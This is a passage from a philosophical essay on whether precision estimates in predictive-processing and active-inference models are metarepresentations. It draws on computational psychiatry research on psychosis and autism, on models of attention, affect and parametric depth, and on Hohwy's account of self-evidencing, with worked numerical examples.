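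The deflationary side therefore has to show that a first-order content explains what the precision does at least as well as a content about the network's own signals. The calculation about the noise is enough to show this for posterior precision, because the width of the belief affects the decision only through the probabilities it gives to different durations. It is not enough for every sensory precision. For example, no calculation of risk could settle whether the one-camera network's low precision was about the fog or the faulty chip.

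The argument also does not cover networks that assess their finished beliefs. Suppose a second network receives the first one's estimate, the estimate's precision and the time it took to settle, and learns to predict how often the first network's answers are wrong. After a slow and unsteady inference, the first network may assign 84% to "long" although such answers have been right only 60% of the time. The second network corrects the figure to 60%. This lowers the value of answering from about 5.0 pellets to 3.6, and the system declines to answer. The first network's belief about the noise and the rewards have not changed, so they no longer explain the decision.

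A first-order explanation could be extended to say the system has learned that pressing "long" brings less reward in these circumstances. An experimenter could test this by changing the action and the reward. If the system has only learned about the lever, the correction should disappear when the system has to reproduce the length of the noise instead. If the correction is about the estimate, it should persist in the new task but disappear when the first network reaches the same estimate by a fast and reliable route. A correction that fits this second pattern would be difficult to explain without a state that tracks the accuracy of another state.

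O'Neill (2025) describes an emerging view on which metacognitive judgements evaluate propositions about a self-model of one's own cognition. The second network needs much less than that, since it could predict errors without representing them as its own. It is closer to the model-free metacognition that Carruthers and Williams now accept. Learning precisions from past errors is not enough to make Granier and colleagues' network metacognitive even in this sense, because its precision helps to form the estimate, whereas the second network evaluates an estimate that already exists.

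Low precision might still come to mean something like "unknown" in a network that used it to start a search for information. Suppose the network listened to the noise again whenever its posterior precision fell below 10, and stopped once it rose above that level. Low precision would then have a role similar to that of curiosity. But the network could also be comparing the value of listening again with the value of answering now, using only the probabilities it assigns to how long the noise lasted. There would be reason to favour the content "unknown" if the network searched because it had tried and failed to retrieve an answer, even though its probabilities and the expected rewards gave it no more reason to search than before.

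## When precision estimates are wrong: evidence from psychosis and autism

Computational psychiatry tries to explain symptoms by finding which step in a model of the brain's computations has gone wrong. Estimating precision is an obvious candidate, because a network with sensible predictions and working senses can still reach false conclusions if it weights them badly. Such errors also bear on whether precision estimates have representational content, since a representation must be something that can be false, and a patient's precision estimates may be false for years.

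Suppose a listener in a silent room expects a sound of loudness 10, on a scale where silence is 0. If the expectation has a precision of 1 and the sensory precision is 4, the estimate is 2, which is faint enough to dismiss. If the sensory precision is only 0.25, the estimate is 8, and the listener hears a sound that isn't there. The estimate is also 8 if the sensory precision stays at 4 but the precision of the expectation rises to 16. *Active Inference and Auditory Hallucinations* treats these as two routes to the same overconfidence in the prior. Posterior precision is 1.25 on the first route and 20 on the second, so a listener on the second route should be much surer of what she heard.

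### Psychosis as misplaced precision

The main symptoms of psychosis are hallucinations and delusions (false beliefs that persist despite contrary evidence). In *The Computational Anatomy of Psychosis*, Adams, Stephan and colleagues (2013) trace both symptoms, and several other signs of schizophrenia, to errors in how the brain encodes precision. Their simulations change only one thing, lowering the precision of high-level prior beliefs relative to sensory precision. Small prediction errors then carry too much weight and seem to need explaining.

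Adams and colleagues illustrate this with a driver whose temperature warning light is too sensitive. He takes the car to a garage, which finds no fault, but the light keeps flashing. He starts to suspect the garage, and then the guide that recommended it. His suspicion is reasonable for someone who trusts the light, though it looks paranoid to anyone who hasn't seen it. They call the fault metacognitive because it rests on a belief (that the light is precise) about another belief (that the engine is overheating).

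But in the example, the light is too sensitive and the driver also wrongly trusts it. A driver who knew the light was too sensitive could ignore it, and only the misplaced trust is a false belief about the light. Adams and colleagues suppose that a single quantity in the brain plays the role of both the light's sensitivity and the driver's trust. This is the gain of the neurons that signal prediction errors, or how strongly they respond to a given input. Too high a gain resembles the oversensitive light at least as much as it resembles the driver's trust, so the example doesn't show that the brain's fault is metacognitive.

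In *The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis*, Sterzer, Adams and colleagues (2018) review the evidence for this account, which they call the canonical one. People with psychosis resist some visual illusions that depend on prior beliefs. They are worse at smoothly following a moving target with their eyes, but better at tracking unpredictable changes in its motion. Adams and colleagues mention the hollow-mask illusion, in which most people see the inside of a mask as an ordinary face that bulges outwards. During psychosis, patients are more likely to see the mask as it is. Their expectation that faces bulge outwards may have too little precision for a world in which nearly all faces do, yet they see the mask correctly. So if the precision is false, it must be false about something other than the mask.

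Hallucinations are harder to explain with the canonical account, which proposes weak priors, because hearing a voice in silence seems to require strong expectations. Sterzer and colleagues describe two explanations. The brain may fail to damp the sensory effects of its own inner speech, which then seems to come from someone else, or it may give its expectations too much precision. They suggest that both faults could occur in the same person at different levels of the hierarchy, with strong high-level beliefs compensating for weak low-level ones. Delusions raise a similar problem, since weak priors might explain why a delusion forms but not why it resists contrary evidence.

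### Conditioned hallucinations

The best-known evidence for strong priors comes from an experiment that made people hear tones that weren't there. In *Pavlovian conditioning-induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors*, Powers, Mathys and Corlett (2017) recruited four groups to distinguish the effects of hearing voices from those of being ill. Fifteen people had a psychotic illness and heard voices, 14 had a similar illness but heard none, 15 heard voices daily without a diagnosis, and 15 had neither voices nor illness.

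Each person listened for a tone in white noise while a checkerboard appeared on a screen. The experimenters had first measured how loud the tone had to be for that person to detect it. Early in the task, a tone at this threshold usually accompanied the checkerboard, so people learned to expect it. Over 360 trials, the tone was fainter or absent more and more often. If someone reported a tone when there was none, the experimenters counted this as a conditioned hallucination.

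All four groups had conditioned hallucinations, but people who heard voices in daily life had more of them, whether or not they were ill, and were more confident in them. The groups detected tones at threshold about equally well and differed only when the tone was absent or so faint that people would normally detect it a quarter of the time. Brain areas that respond to tones were also more active during conditioned hallucinations than when people correctly reported silence. This suggests that people heard something and were not just guessing.

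Powers and colleagues then fitted a model with three levels of belief: whether a tone was present, how strongly the checkerboard predicted one, and how quickly that association was changing (its volatility). Another parameter, ν, is the weight of the expectation relative to the sensory evidence. If someone's expectation gives the tone a probability of 80% and the sound gives it 0%, the weighted average is 40% when ν is 1 and 60% when ν is 3. The people who heard voices had higher values of ν, regardless of diagnosis. The people with a psychotic illness, whether or not they heard voices, were slower to recognise that the association was becoming less stable.

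Because ν is a relative weight, a high value could mean either that the expectation had too much precision or that the evidence had too little. The result about volatility is easier to interpret. The association between checkerboards and tones is part of the experiment, so anyone who misjudged how fast it was changing was wrong about the world. Powers and colleagues also measured how well people's confidence distinguished their correct answers from their errors, and found no significant difference between the groups. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest difference, but the result doesn't support the idea that the fault is metacognitive.

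### Later studies of hallucinations

The main finding has replicated. *Conditioned Hallucinations and Prior Overweighting Are State-Sensitive Markers of Hallucination Susceptibility* (2022) reports that people who have hallucinated more often recently have more conditioned hallucinations, and that the two rates change together. Martin, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Individual threat-relevance accelerates belief-updating in conditioned hallucinations*, ran a preregistered online version with 447 people, who saw spiders or flowers in place of the checkerboard. People more prone to hallucinations again reported hearing absent tones more often and with more confidence, and relied more on their expectations. But the effect was small. An increase of one standard deviation in proneness was associated with an increase of about an eighth of a standard deviation in the weight of the expectation.

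Results from other tasks are broadly similar. Medcalf-Bell, Moseley and Barkus (2026), in *Hallucinations and auditory-verbal signal detection studies*, combined 15 studies, with 1,391 participants, in which people listened for a voice in noise. People who hallucinated or were prone to hallucinations were more inclined to report hearing a voice, by about 0.56 standard deviations, although the effect size varied a lot between studies. Among people without a diagnosis, those more prone to hallucinations were also slightly worse at telling voices from noise, but the five studies of patients did not show this. Tarasi and Romei (2026), in *Predictive Inference Alterations in Psychosis Proneness Show Task‐Dependent Signatures*, gave people explicit cues about what they would probably see. In both a detection task and a motion task, people with more psychosis-like experiences gave more weight to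 the cues and less to the stimulus. However, Tarasi and Romei note that in earlier research even the direction of such effects differed between tasks.

A readiness to report voices need not come from a strong perceptual prior. Buck, Iigaya and Horga (2025), in *Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability*, simulated a listener much like someone in a noisy subway station who wonders whether anyone called her name. They wanted the model to produce the two usual signs, frequent reports of absent signals and high confidence in them. When the strong prior consisted only of learning slowly from new evidence, the model produced neither. It produced both when the listener also began with a bias towards expecting either a signal or a reward for saying yes. Standard tasks can't distinguish these two biases. Powers and colleagues' brain scans are some evidence against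 the reward explanation in their own participants. Buck and colleagues propose a better test, which varies the probability of a signal separately from the reward for reporting one.

### Autism

Autistic people often strongly prefer sameness and are unusually sensitive to sounds, lights or textures. Elizabeth Pellicano and David Burr proposed in 2012 that autistic people's perception depends less on prior beliefs. In *Precise Minds in Uncertain Worlds* (2014), Van de Cruys and colleagues instead proposed that the autistic brain gives prediction errors a precision that is too high and too inflexible. Even trivial deviations from what a person expects would then seem to matter, which could make a noisy classroom overwhelming and a fixed routine a relief. As Sterzer and colleagues point out, these models are strikingly similar to the account of psychosis, so they still have to explain why similar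 faults would lead to such different conditions.

A third proposal is that autistic people overestimate volatility, or how changeable their environment is. In *Adults with Autism Overestimate the Volatility of the Sensory Environment*, Lawson, Mathys and Rees (2017) had people identify pictures after hearing tones that predicted them, and changed how reliable the predictions were. Unexpected pictures surprised the autistic adults less than the other adults, as measured by their response times and pupils. In their model, this happens because autistic adults learn too much about volatility. Someone who thinks the rules are always changing has less definite expectations, so unexpected events surprise them less.

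The evidence from autism is mixed. Manning and colleagues (2017) had 34 autistic children choose between two treasure chests, one of which was more likely to contain the reward. In one condition the better chest stayed the same, and in the other it changed every 20 trials. The autistic children and the comparison group both learned faster when the better chest kept changing, and to a similar extent. If the autistic children had misjudged volatility, the two groups should have adjusted their learning differently. Angeletos Chrysaitis and Seriès (2023) reviewed ten years of research on Bayesian theories of autism and found that a slight majority of studies showed no difference in the use of priors. Many of the studies were too small to detect a modest difference, so this doesn't refute the theories, but the positive results need replication.

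### Can precision explain any result?

These accounts are very flexible. In the canonical account of psychosis, priors are too weak, while *Predictive coding and neurocomputational psychiatry* describes schizophrenia as giving priors too much weight, and some evidence supports each view. Sterzer and colleagues themselves warn that a theory flexible enough to explain everything would be of little use.

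Bowman, Collins and colleagues examine the problem in recordings of brain activity in *Is Predictive Coding Falsifiable?* (2023). In the simplest version of predictive coding, the response to a stimulus reflects the prediction error, so an unexpected stimulus should evoke a larger response than an expected one. Sometimes the expected stimulus evokes the larger response, and a defender of the theory can reply that the brain gave it more precision, which multiplied a small error into a large response. If this reply is always available, no pattern of responses could count against the theory.

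Bowman and colleagues answer that higher precision should have other effects as well. In their simulation, precision π determines how quickly a neuron responds to its input, according to

ρ = τ + (1 − τ)(1 − exp(−π)),

where ρ is the neuron's responsiveness and τ is its responsiveness at zero precision. If τ is 0.05, raising π from 0 to 0.54 raises ρ from 0.05 to about 0.45. A more responsive neuron reaches a higher peak and also reaches it sooner, so the response should have a shorter latency and contain higher frequencies. If the brain merely recruited more neurons, the response would be larger but no earlier. An expected stimulus that evoked a larger response without a shorter latency would therefore be evidence against the explanation by precision.

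They suggest a second test based on the idea that sensory noise and attention both act on precision. If so, attention should have no further effect once the experimenter has removed enough noise for precision to reach its maximum.

These are real tests, but they assume that the brain implements precision as gain. They also don't apply directly to much of the evidence about hallucinations, because researchers inferred the weight of the prior from people's yes or no reports of what they heard, which don't measure the frequency of brain responses. *The promise of layer-specific neuroimaging for testing predictive coding theories of psychosis* similarly argues that a lack of direct physiological measures has left the proposed models with too few constraints. Even if a patient's brain responses had the predicted latency and frequency, this would confirm a change in gain without showing what the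 gain represents.

### From miscalibration to misrepresentation

The clinical evidence suggests an argument that precision estimates are representations:

1. A precision estimate can be too high or too low.
2. If it can be wrong in this way, there is a condition under which it would be correct.
3. A state that has such a condition, and that guides what the system does, is a representation.
4. Precision estimates guide what the system does, so they are representations.

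The first premise is surely true, but it is hard to show that a particular patient's precision is wrong. Someone with noisier hearing ought to rely more on expectation. In the example of the silent room, a sensory precision of 0.25 led to a false sound, but it was correct if the listener's hearing had a variance of 4. The hallucination would then come from a true estimate of an unreliable signal. Tarasi and Romei found lower perceptual sensitivity in people with more psychosis-like experiences, which makes this plausible. To establish an error, researchers have to compare the weight people give their senses with the weight that would be best for them, not with the weight other people give.

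*Effects of Hallucination Proneness and Sensory Resolution on Prior Biases* comes closer to this by asking people to estimate time intervals. Suppose the intervals average 600 milliseconds, and a person's sense of each one is typically off by 100. If the intervals also typically differ from their average by 100, she should give the average half the weight. If they typically differ by 200, she should give it only a fifth. When an interval feels like 800 milliseconds, she should then estimate 760, but she will estimate 700 if she still gives the average half the weight. Hallucination-prone people made this kind of error, relying too much on their expectations, especially when the intervals varied widely. This looks like a real miscalibration, but it is most naturally an error about the world, because they failed to take into account the range of the intervals, which the experimenters had chosen.

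The second premise is more doubtful, because a setting can be wrong without being false, as when a hearing aid is too loud for its wearer. Adams and colleagues link misplaced precision to abnormal function in glutamate and dopamine receptors, and a deflationist could say that these receptors just leave the gain too high. The physical cause alone doesn't prove the deflationist right, since a cracked thermometer also misrepresents the temperature because of a physical fault. But a thermometer reading has content whether or not the thermometer is cracked, while it is still in dispute whether precision has content at all.

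Active inference requires the brain to lower sensory precision briefly in order to move. This drop, called sensory attenuation, shows that a useful precision setting can be far from accurate. If precision represents how reliable the signals from a resting arm are, then every healthy movement begins with a false estimate, and a patient whose brain fails to lower precision has the more accurate one. Wiese accepts the first consequence in *Action Is Enabled by Systematic Misrepresentations* (2017). One could instead conclude that sensory precision, at least in movement, is a control setting whose best value depends on what the person is about to do. This is simpler, and it explains why the patient's setting is the faulty one.

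Even if precision estimates are representations, a false one might misrepresent how variable the world is rather than how reliable the system's own signals are. The findings about volatility in both psychosis and autism concern the world. The failure to damp the effects of inner speech is a better candidate for an error about one's own signals, because the brain mishandles signals it produced itself. But the resulting false belief may simply be that someone else is speaking. Whether a brain can also judge an experience to be real or imagined is a separate question from how much precision it assigns.

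Another possible clue is that people prone to hallucinations in one sense tend to be prone to them in another. Martin and colleagues cite a visual version of the conditioning task in which people who reported hearing things in daily life and people who reported seeing things were both more susceptible. *Psychosis Risk is Associated with Increased Multimodal Reports of Socially Salient Content* found, in more than 800 adolescents and young adults, that those with more symptoms like hallucinations and delusions were more likely to report both faces and speech in degraded stimuli. These results count against an error about one particular scene. However, a general expectation that the world is full of faces and voices would also carry over between scenes and senses.

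None of these findings clearly favours the view that patients misrepresent their own signals. A more direct experiment would have patients judge how loud a tone was, sometimes by listening and sometimes by reading a meter whose errors were as large as those of their hearing. If they underestimated the reliability of their hearing, they would rely too much on their expectations when listening but not when reading the meter. If they underestimated how much the tones varied, they would rely too much on their expectations in both cases.

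## Beliefs about beliefs in layered active inference models

A patient who relies too little on her hearing might believe it is less reliable than it is, or she might only have its precision set too low. These two descriptions don't differ in a network that just computes precision as a single number and applies it. In some active inference models, researchers add a further level that infers why precision is high or low, and they describe the result as beliefs about beliefs.

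### Two kinds of depth

*On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* (Whyte, Corcoran and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way of stacking levels, in which the states that one level infers serve as observations for the next. In one of the paper's models, the lower level identifies each tone in a sequence, and the higher level infers whether all the tones are the same or one is different. The higher level predicts the content of the lower one, because a sequence of identical tones makes another identical tone likely. But it represents the sequence, which is as much a part of the world as the tones are.

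Parametric depth is different. Sandved-Smith (2025), in *A Computational Model of Minimal Phenomenal Experience (MPE)*, defines it as the addition of a level that takes the parameters of the level below as its input. Let o be an observation, s its cause, h a state at the higher level, and γ the precision of the link between s and o. The two arrangements are

ordinary depth: p(o | s) p(s | h),

parametric depth: p(o | s, γ) p(γ | h) p(s).

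With ordinary depth, h makes some causes more probable than others, while with parametric depth it changes how strongly an observation favours one cause over another. A model can have both kinds of depth.

"Parameter" can mean a parameter of the generative model or a parameter of a belief. In the thermometer example, the sensory precision of 4 is a parameter of the generative model and describes how readings scatter around the temperature. The mean of 8 and the posterior precision of 5 are parameters of the resulting belief. *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (2024) uses the second meaning when it counts a system as metacognitive if its higher internal states encode beliefs about the parameters of its lower beliefs about the world. A state with the content "the lower estimate is 8, with a precision of 5" would clearly be a metarepresentation, because it would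 be false if the lower estimate were 7, whatever the temperature. A belief that the thermometer has a precision of 4 is a much weaker candidate, and the main simulations of parametric depth infer precisions of the generative model, like this one.

### A simulated lapse of attention

Sandved-Smith, Hesp and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a computational phenomenology of mental action*, modelled someone trying to stay focused on a task while her mind wanders. In the simulation, the lowest of the model's three levels infers whether a tone is an ordinary one or an occasional odd one. The middle level infers whether she is focused or distracted, and this attentional state sets the sensory precision of the lowest level. The top level has states of high and low meta-awareness, the capacity to notice what one is currently conscious of. These states set the precision with which the middle level infers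 attention.

Because the states are discrete, precision is an exponent here instead of an inverse variance. Bellingrath (2024), in *The emergence of subjective temporality*, gives the rule. If A(o | s) is the probability of hearing o when the tone is s, a precision of γ changes it to

A(o | s)^γ / Σ A(o′ | s)^γ,

where the sum covers everything the agent could hear. Suppose an odd tone sounds odd 75% of the time and ordinary 25% of the time. A precision of 2 sharpens the 75% to 90%, and a precision of 0.5 flattens it to about 63%. At a precision of zero it is 50%, and hearing the tone tells the agent nothing. The attentional state supplies γ. If the agent gives a probability of q to being focused, a simple way to write the link is

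γ = q · γ(focused) + (1 − q) · γ(distracted).

The agent judges its attention by the precision at which its lowest level is working. Suppose this precision is high 80% of the time when the agent is focused and 20% of the time when it is distracted, and the agent is 90% sure that it is focused. One low value then raises the probability of distraction from 10% to about 31%. High meta-awareness, with an exponent of 2, sharpens the 80% to 94%, so the same low value raises the probability of distraction to 64%. Low meta-awareness, with an exponent of 0.5, flattens the 80% to 67%, so the probability of distraction rises only to 18%. An agent with low meta-awareness would need four low values in a row to conclude that it was probably distracted.

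In the simulation, the agent prefers to be focused, but its attention sometimes lapses. Once it infers that it is distracted, it can recover through a mental action, which is a choice that changes its own attentional state. Whyte and colleagues report that when meta-awareness was low, the agent stayed distracted for longer and noticed the lapse only when an odd tone caused an error large enough to revise its beliefs throughout the hierarchy. They consider the model a "computational conceptual analysis", which makes a verbal theory exact but does not yet explain data. Sandved-Smith and colleagues also left fitting the model to behaviour and brain activity for later.

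A system can also lose and regain focus without inferring anything about its attention. The network in *Modeling autonomous shifts between focus state and mind-wandering* alternates between relying on sensory input and on its expectations. It tends to switch to sensory input when its average recent error approaches an upper threshold, and back when the error approaches a lower one. This rule uses only the size of the errors, so losing and regaining focus is not in itself evidence that a system has beliefs about its attention.

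### Affect as confidence in one's plans

Sandved-Smith and colleagues were extending a model by Hesp and colleagues of valence, or how good or bad a feeling is. The lower level of that model chooses between plans using a policy precision, and new observations change the plans' probabilities. As Whyte and colleagues explain, what matters for valence is whether the change favours the plans that the agent already expected to work. If π₀ and π are the probabilities before and after the observation, and G is a plan's score, with lower scores better, one can write this as

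affective charge = Σ (π₀ − π) G.

In the earlier example, two plans with scores of 1 and 2 have probabilities of 73% and 27% at a policy precision of 1. The charge is about +0.17 if an observation raises the better plan's probability to 90%, and about −0.23 if the observation lowers it to 50%.

A higher level treats the charge as an observation, infers a positive or negative valence state from it, and raises or lowers the policy precision accordingly. When the precision falls, the agent relies more on its habits. Adjusting precision this way improved performance in a reversal learning task, in which the best option changes without warning. *The Role of Valence and Meta-awareness in Mirror Self-recognition* (2022) similarly found that an agent without affective states kept repeating the same actions after its environment had changed. *I like therefore I can, and I can therefore I like* notes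 that the process works in simulation but that its neural mechanism remains unclear. Deane (2021), in *Consciousness in active inference*, proposes that estimating the precision of one's own action model underlies phenomenal consciousness.

Affective charge is a good candidate for a metarepresentation by Shea's criterion. It compares two of the agent's probability distributions, the agent uses it to revise its confidence, and the same outcome would have produced a different charge if the agent had expected a different plan to work.

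The valence state is harder to classify. After a reversal, a negative state could mean "my plans are unreliable" or "actions have unpredictable results here", and both would be true. For a beginner at a well-tuned piano, only the first is true, because the keys are predictable but her plans keep failing. The model would still respond to her failures as it responds to a reversal, by inferring negative valence and lowering the precision, so it cannot distinguish a poor plan from a changeable world.

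### The same mathematics without a self

Parametric depth is also common in models that nobody regards as self-aware. One is the hierarchical Gaussian filter, a model of learning that Christoph Mathys and colleagues introduced in 2011. Powers and colleagues fitted a version of it to conditioned hallucinations. The filter tracks a changing quantity x together with its volatility z:

x(now) ~ N(x(before), exp(κz + ω)).

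So x drifts from its previous value with a variance that depends on z, while κ and ω are constants. Suppose the filter's estimate of a temperature has a variance of 1, and the thermometer's error has a variance of 4. If the filter estimates that the temperature drifts with a variance of 1 between readings, it corrects its temperature estimate by (1 + 1)/(1 + 1 + 4), or a third, of each prediction error. If its estimate of the drift variance rises to 11, it corrects by three quarters of the error.

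The filter therefore infers the temperature's volatility, which governs its own learning, and this is enough for parametric depth. But its belief about volatility is false if the temperature drifts faster or slower than the filter infers, whether or not anyone is trying to learn the temperature.

The attention model has much the same form, since a higher state sets the spread of a distribution at a lower level. Relabelling its attentional states "quiet room" and "noisy room" would leave every equation unchanged. Including mental action does not show that these states represent attention rather than the room, because a physical action such as closing a window can also make tones easier to hear.

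The attention model differs from the hierarchical Gaussian filter in how its variables relate to the agent. In the simulation, the agent has an actual attentional state that affects how it processes tones, and it can be wrong about this state. It may take itself to be focused while distracted, even if it identifies every tone correctly. Neither the tones nor the room would explain that mistake. The hierarchical Gaussian filter cannot be wrong about itself in a comparable way.

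The attentional belief therefore represents the agent's own processing, but it is not obviously a belief about a belief. The middle level responds to the precision at which the agent is hearing tones, and would respond the same way whichever tone the agent thought it had heard. By Shea's criterion, the attentional belief is more like remarking that a price tag came from a dot-matrix printer than that the price has gone up. To count as a metarepresentation in the broader sense used here, it would have to represent the perceptual belief as unreliable, not just hearing as currently poor.

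### The hyper-model of the Beautiful Loop Theory

The Beautiful Loop Theory extends the inference of precision to the whole hierarchy. In *A beautiful loop*, Laukkonen, Friston and Chandaria (2025) propose three conditions for consciousness. The system must simulate a world model. Inferences must compete to enter that model, and only those that coherently reduce long-term uncertainty succeed. Finally, the system must share the resulting beliefs recurrently throughout its hierarchy, a condition they call epistemic depth. Formally, they propose a hyper-model whose states encode and control the weighting rules for every layer of inference.

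They conclude that "the world model contains the knowledge that it exists". They distinguish this from self-consciousness because the knowledge is not located in any one part of the model. In the interview *Consciousness Catching Its Own Tail*, Laukkonen explains that the system feeds its world model back into the hierarchy that produced it, so the model contains itself. He says that the hyper-model tracks all the precisions and the relations between the levels, and that formalising the loop is still a challenge.

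A much simpler model, from *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), illustrates what inferring a shared precision can add. A single unknown number τ multiplies the precision of the prior and of every cue, and represents the overall reliability of the agent's inference. In the earlier example, a prediction of 0 degrees with a precision of 1 and two thermometers, each with a precision of 4, gave a posterior precision of 9 whether or not the readings agreed. Suppose instead that τ multiplies all three precisions and starts with a gamma distribution (a standard choice for an unknown precision) with shape and rate both equal to 1. If both thermometers read 0, the expected value of τ rises from 1 to 2, and the expected posterior precision is 18. If they read 10 and −10, the expected value of τ falls to about 0.005, and the expected posterior precision to about 0.045.

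The agent's confidence now depends on how well its evidence fits together, which is progress for the positive proposal. However, a low τ also implies that temperatures and thermometers vary more than usual, which is a claim about the outside world. A hyper-model might do better because it covers the middle layers of a network, where precision measures how far one of the network's estimates falls from another's prediction. If it compared these precisions across layers, it could learn that one layer was consistently overconfident, which would be hard to describe as a fact about the outside world.

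Even so, the step from the hyper-model to knowledge of its own existence is doubtful. Feeding a model back into the system repeats its content without necessarily making the model part of that content, just as a newspaper delivered to its own newsroom is still about the day's events. The content "this model exists" also could never be false while the model contained it, which was the problem with states that represent only their own occurrence. A hyper-model is much better suited to supply the content "my estimates are usually accurate", which could be false. The theory would be stronger if it claimed that the world model represents its own reliability instead of its own existence.

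The evidence that Laukkonen cites doesn't fill this gap. Communication between brain regions breaks down under anaesthetics such as propofol and when experienced meditators bring about a brief cessation of consciousness. These findings suggest that consciousness depends on sharing information widely, which other theories also predict, but they don't show that any of the shared information is about the sharing itself. *Awareness of being* suggests that epistemic depth might come from attending to one's own balance between sensation and expectation, but calls the connection speculative.

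In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Ma and Kanai (2026) discuss Lerchner's more general criticism that loops of this kind reproduce the structure of introspection without any intrinsic meaning. They reply that a system's causal organisation does not depend on how an observer labels it, but leave open whether the theory's belief variables belong to the system or to the modeller. They also describe what would count against applying the theory to a given system, such as an external scheduler deciding which inferences enter the world model, when the beliefs should compete by interacting with each other.

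### Higher-order or same-order

Sandved-Smith argues that an inference about attention and an inference about a tone are not two states, although they look like two, which would fit a higher-order theory. The argument is part of a model of minimal phenomenal experience, or "pure awareness", which some experienced meditators describe as an awareness of awareness itself with little or no other content. The model extends parametric depth from sensory precision to the precisions of transitions, preferences and policies, and adds a third level that infers the current level of meta-awareness. The paper specifies the model in detail but does not simulate it.

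According to Sandved-Smith, the hierarchy does not contain a separate observer looking down on the rest, because one probability distribution captures the beliefs at every level and the agent experiences them all at once. But having one distribution is not the same as having one state that represents itself. Whyte and colleagues note that models of this type treat different sets of hidden states as independent. If this holds across the three levels, then

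q(tone, attention, meta-awareness) = q(tone) · q(attention) · q(meta-awareness),

and the single distribution is just three beliefs multiplied together. Even without that assumption, a distribution that gave a probability of 5% to "the tone is odd and I am distracted" would be about the tone and the agent's attention. It would not be about the 5%.

A same-order theorist could instead appeal to Kriegel's idea of a complex, in which a real psychological process integrates a perception with an awareness of it. The levels of these models influence each other continually, and changing the attentional belief changes the perceptual one. The attentional part can also be mistaken about the processing behind the perceptual part, which meets a requirement that the mean and width of a single belief did not. This is probably the best case for a same-order reading of parametric depth. Its weakness, which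 Kriegel admitted for states with two parts, is that the view may hardly differ from a higher-order theory.

### Whether a regress follows

If a level becomes known only when a higher level represents it, the highest level remains unknown. Bellingrath explains this using Thomas Metzinger's distinction between transparent and opaque representations. A representation is transparent if the system cannot attend to how it constructed the representation, so that the content seems real, and opaque if the system can. Limanowski and Friston (2018), in *‘Seeing the Dark’*, associate opacity with the capacity to direct precision inwards, in introspective attention. Making the highest level opaque would require another level to predict its precision, and that new level would be transparent.

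This is not a problem for a higher-order theory. Rosenthal also allowed the highest thought to go unrepresented, and Sandved-Smith gives a reason for the hierarchy to stop. A precision summarises the level below and changes more slowly, so each new level adds less information. Free energy equals complexity minus accuracy. If a fourth level added 0.3 to accuracy but 0.5 to complexity, it would raise free energy by 0.2, and the agent would do better without it.

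The regress matters more for a hyper-model meant to cover every layer of inference, because the hyper-model itself performs inference. It cannot contain a complete model of itself in addition to its other contents, but it could contain a partial one, just as a book can state its own page count. Suppose the hyper-model held a single figure for the reliability of all the system's estimates, including that figure. The figure's own inaccuracy could be part of what made it false, so it would come closer to a reflexive state than anything in the attention or affect models.

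For the figure to apply to itself, it would also have to affect how the system uses it. If a fall in the figure only led the system to trust its perceptual estimates less, the figure would describe only those estimates. If the system also relied less on the figure and looked for other evidence of its own reliability, there would be some reason to say that the figure applied to itself.

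## Self-evidencing: gathering evidence for one's own model

Few systems, if any, keep an estimate of their own reliability that applies to the estimate itself. Self-evidencing is supposed to be far more common, since according to Friston and others, every system that maintains itself by reducing free energy gathers evidence for its own model. The origin of the term and the mathematics behind it both suggest that a system can do this without representing its model. If it had to represent its model, even a bacterium would have metarepresentations.

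### From footprints to free energy

In 1965 the philosopher of science Carl Hempel called an explanation self-evidencing when the event it explains is an essential part of the only evidence available for the explanation. In *The self-evidencing brain* (2016), the philosopher Jakob Hohwy gives the example of someone who sees a footprint in the snow outside her window and concludes that a burglar has been there. The burglar explains the footprint, which is her reason for believing there was a burglar. Astronomers reason the same way when they explain the reddened light of certain stars by the expansion of the universe and cite that light as evidence of the expansion.

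This circle is harmless until someone doubts the evidence. If a neighbour suggests that hoaxers made the footprint, the householder can't answer by appealing to the burglar and needs independent evidence. Hohwy argues that a brain is always in this position with respect to its sensory input as a whole, because it has no other access to the world.

The "self" in Hempel's term is the hypothesis, which gains support from what it explains. But the householder's hypothesis is about a burglar, not about a hypothesis, and it is false if there was no burglar.

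Hohwy applies the term to systems that reduce free energy. Let o be a system's input, s the hidden causes of the input, m the system's generative model, and q(s) its current belief about the causes. The free energy F is then

F = −log p(o | m) + D[q(s) ‖ p(s | o, m)],

where D measures how far the belief is from the one that Bayes' rule would give. Because D is never negative,

log p(o | m) ≥ −F.

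In statistics, the evidence for a model m is p(o | m), the probability that the model gives to the input o. Negative free energy is a lower bound on the logarithm of this evidence, so reducing free energy raises the bound.

Suppose the householder's model gives a 10% chance of a burglar on any night, an 80% chance of a footprint if a burglar came, and a 2% chance of one otherwise. The probability of a footprint is then 9.8%, and −log p(o | m) is about 2.32. While she still thinks a burglar is 10% likely, D is about 1.22 and the free energy is 3.54. When she raises the probability to 82%, as Bayes' rule requires, D falls to zero and the free energy falls to 2.32.

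With this model, perception can't reduce the free energy any further, but action can. If she swept the snow smooth, her next input would have a probability of 90.2%, and the free energy could fall to about 0.10. She would have increased the evidence for her model in the statistician's sense without learning anything about burglars. In Hohwy's more sensible example, someone who already suspects a burglar goes to the window to look for the footprint that her hypothesis predicts.

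Friston also says that a system that reduces surprise maximises the evidence for its own existence. As Hohwy quotes him, this holds "if we regard the agent as a model of its world". Evidence for the model is then evidence that the agent exists, but the agent need not draw that conclusion itself. A biologist who knew which inputs a bacterium's model predicts could infer from those inputs that the bacterium is alive, while the bacterium infers only where the sugar is. Likewise, in the mathematics, the model assigns probabilities to inputs and their causes, and m is only a label for the model. The model represents nothing about itself unless it also has a variable that stands for m.

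### A thermostat that confirms its model

A thermostat can be self-evidencing in this sense. Suppose its model puts the room at 20 degrees and predicts readings that scatter around 20 with a precision of 1. At a reading of 17, −log p(o | m) is about 5.4. The thermostat cannot revise the 20, so it can improve the match only by changing the reading. It turns on the heater, and when the reading reaches 20, −log p(o | m) has fallen to about 0.9, which means the evidence for its model is 90 times as great.

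Animals regulate their body temperature in a similar way, as Deane explains in *Consciousness in active inference*. Evolution has given them such a precise expectation of a healthy temperature that perception cannot revise it. An animal that is too hot therefore has to fulfil the expectation by acting, for example by looking for shade.

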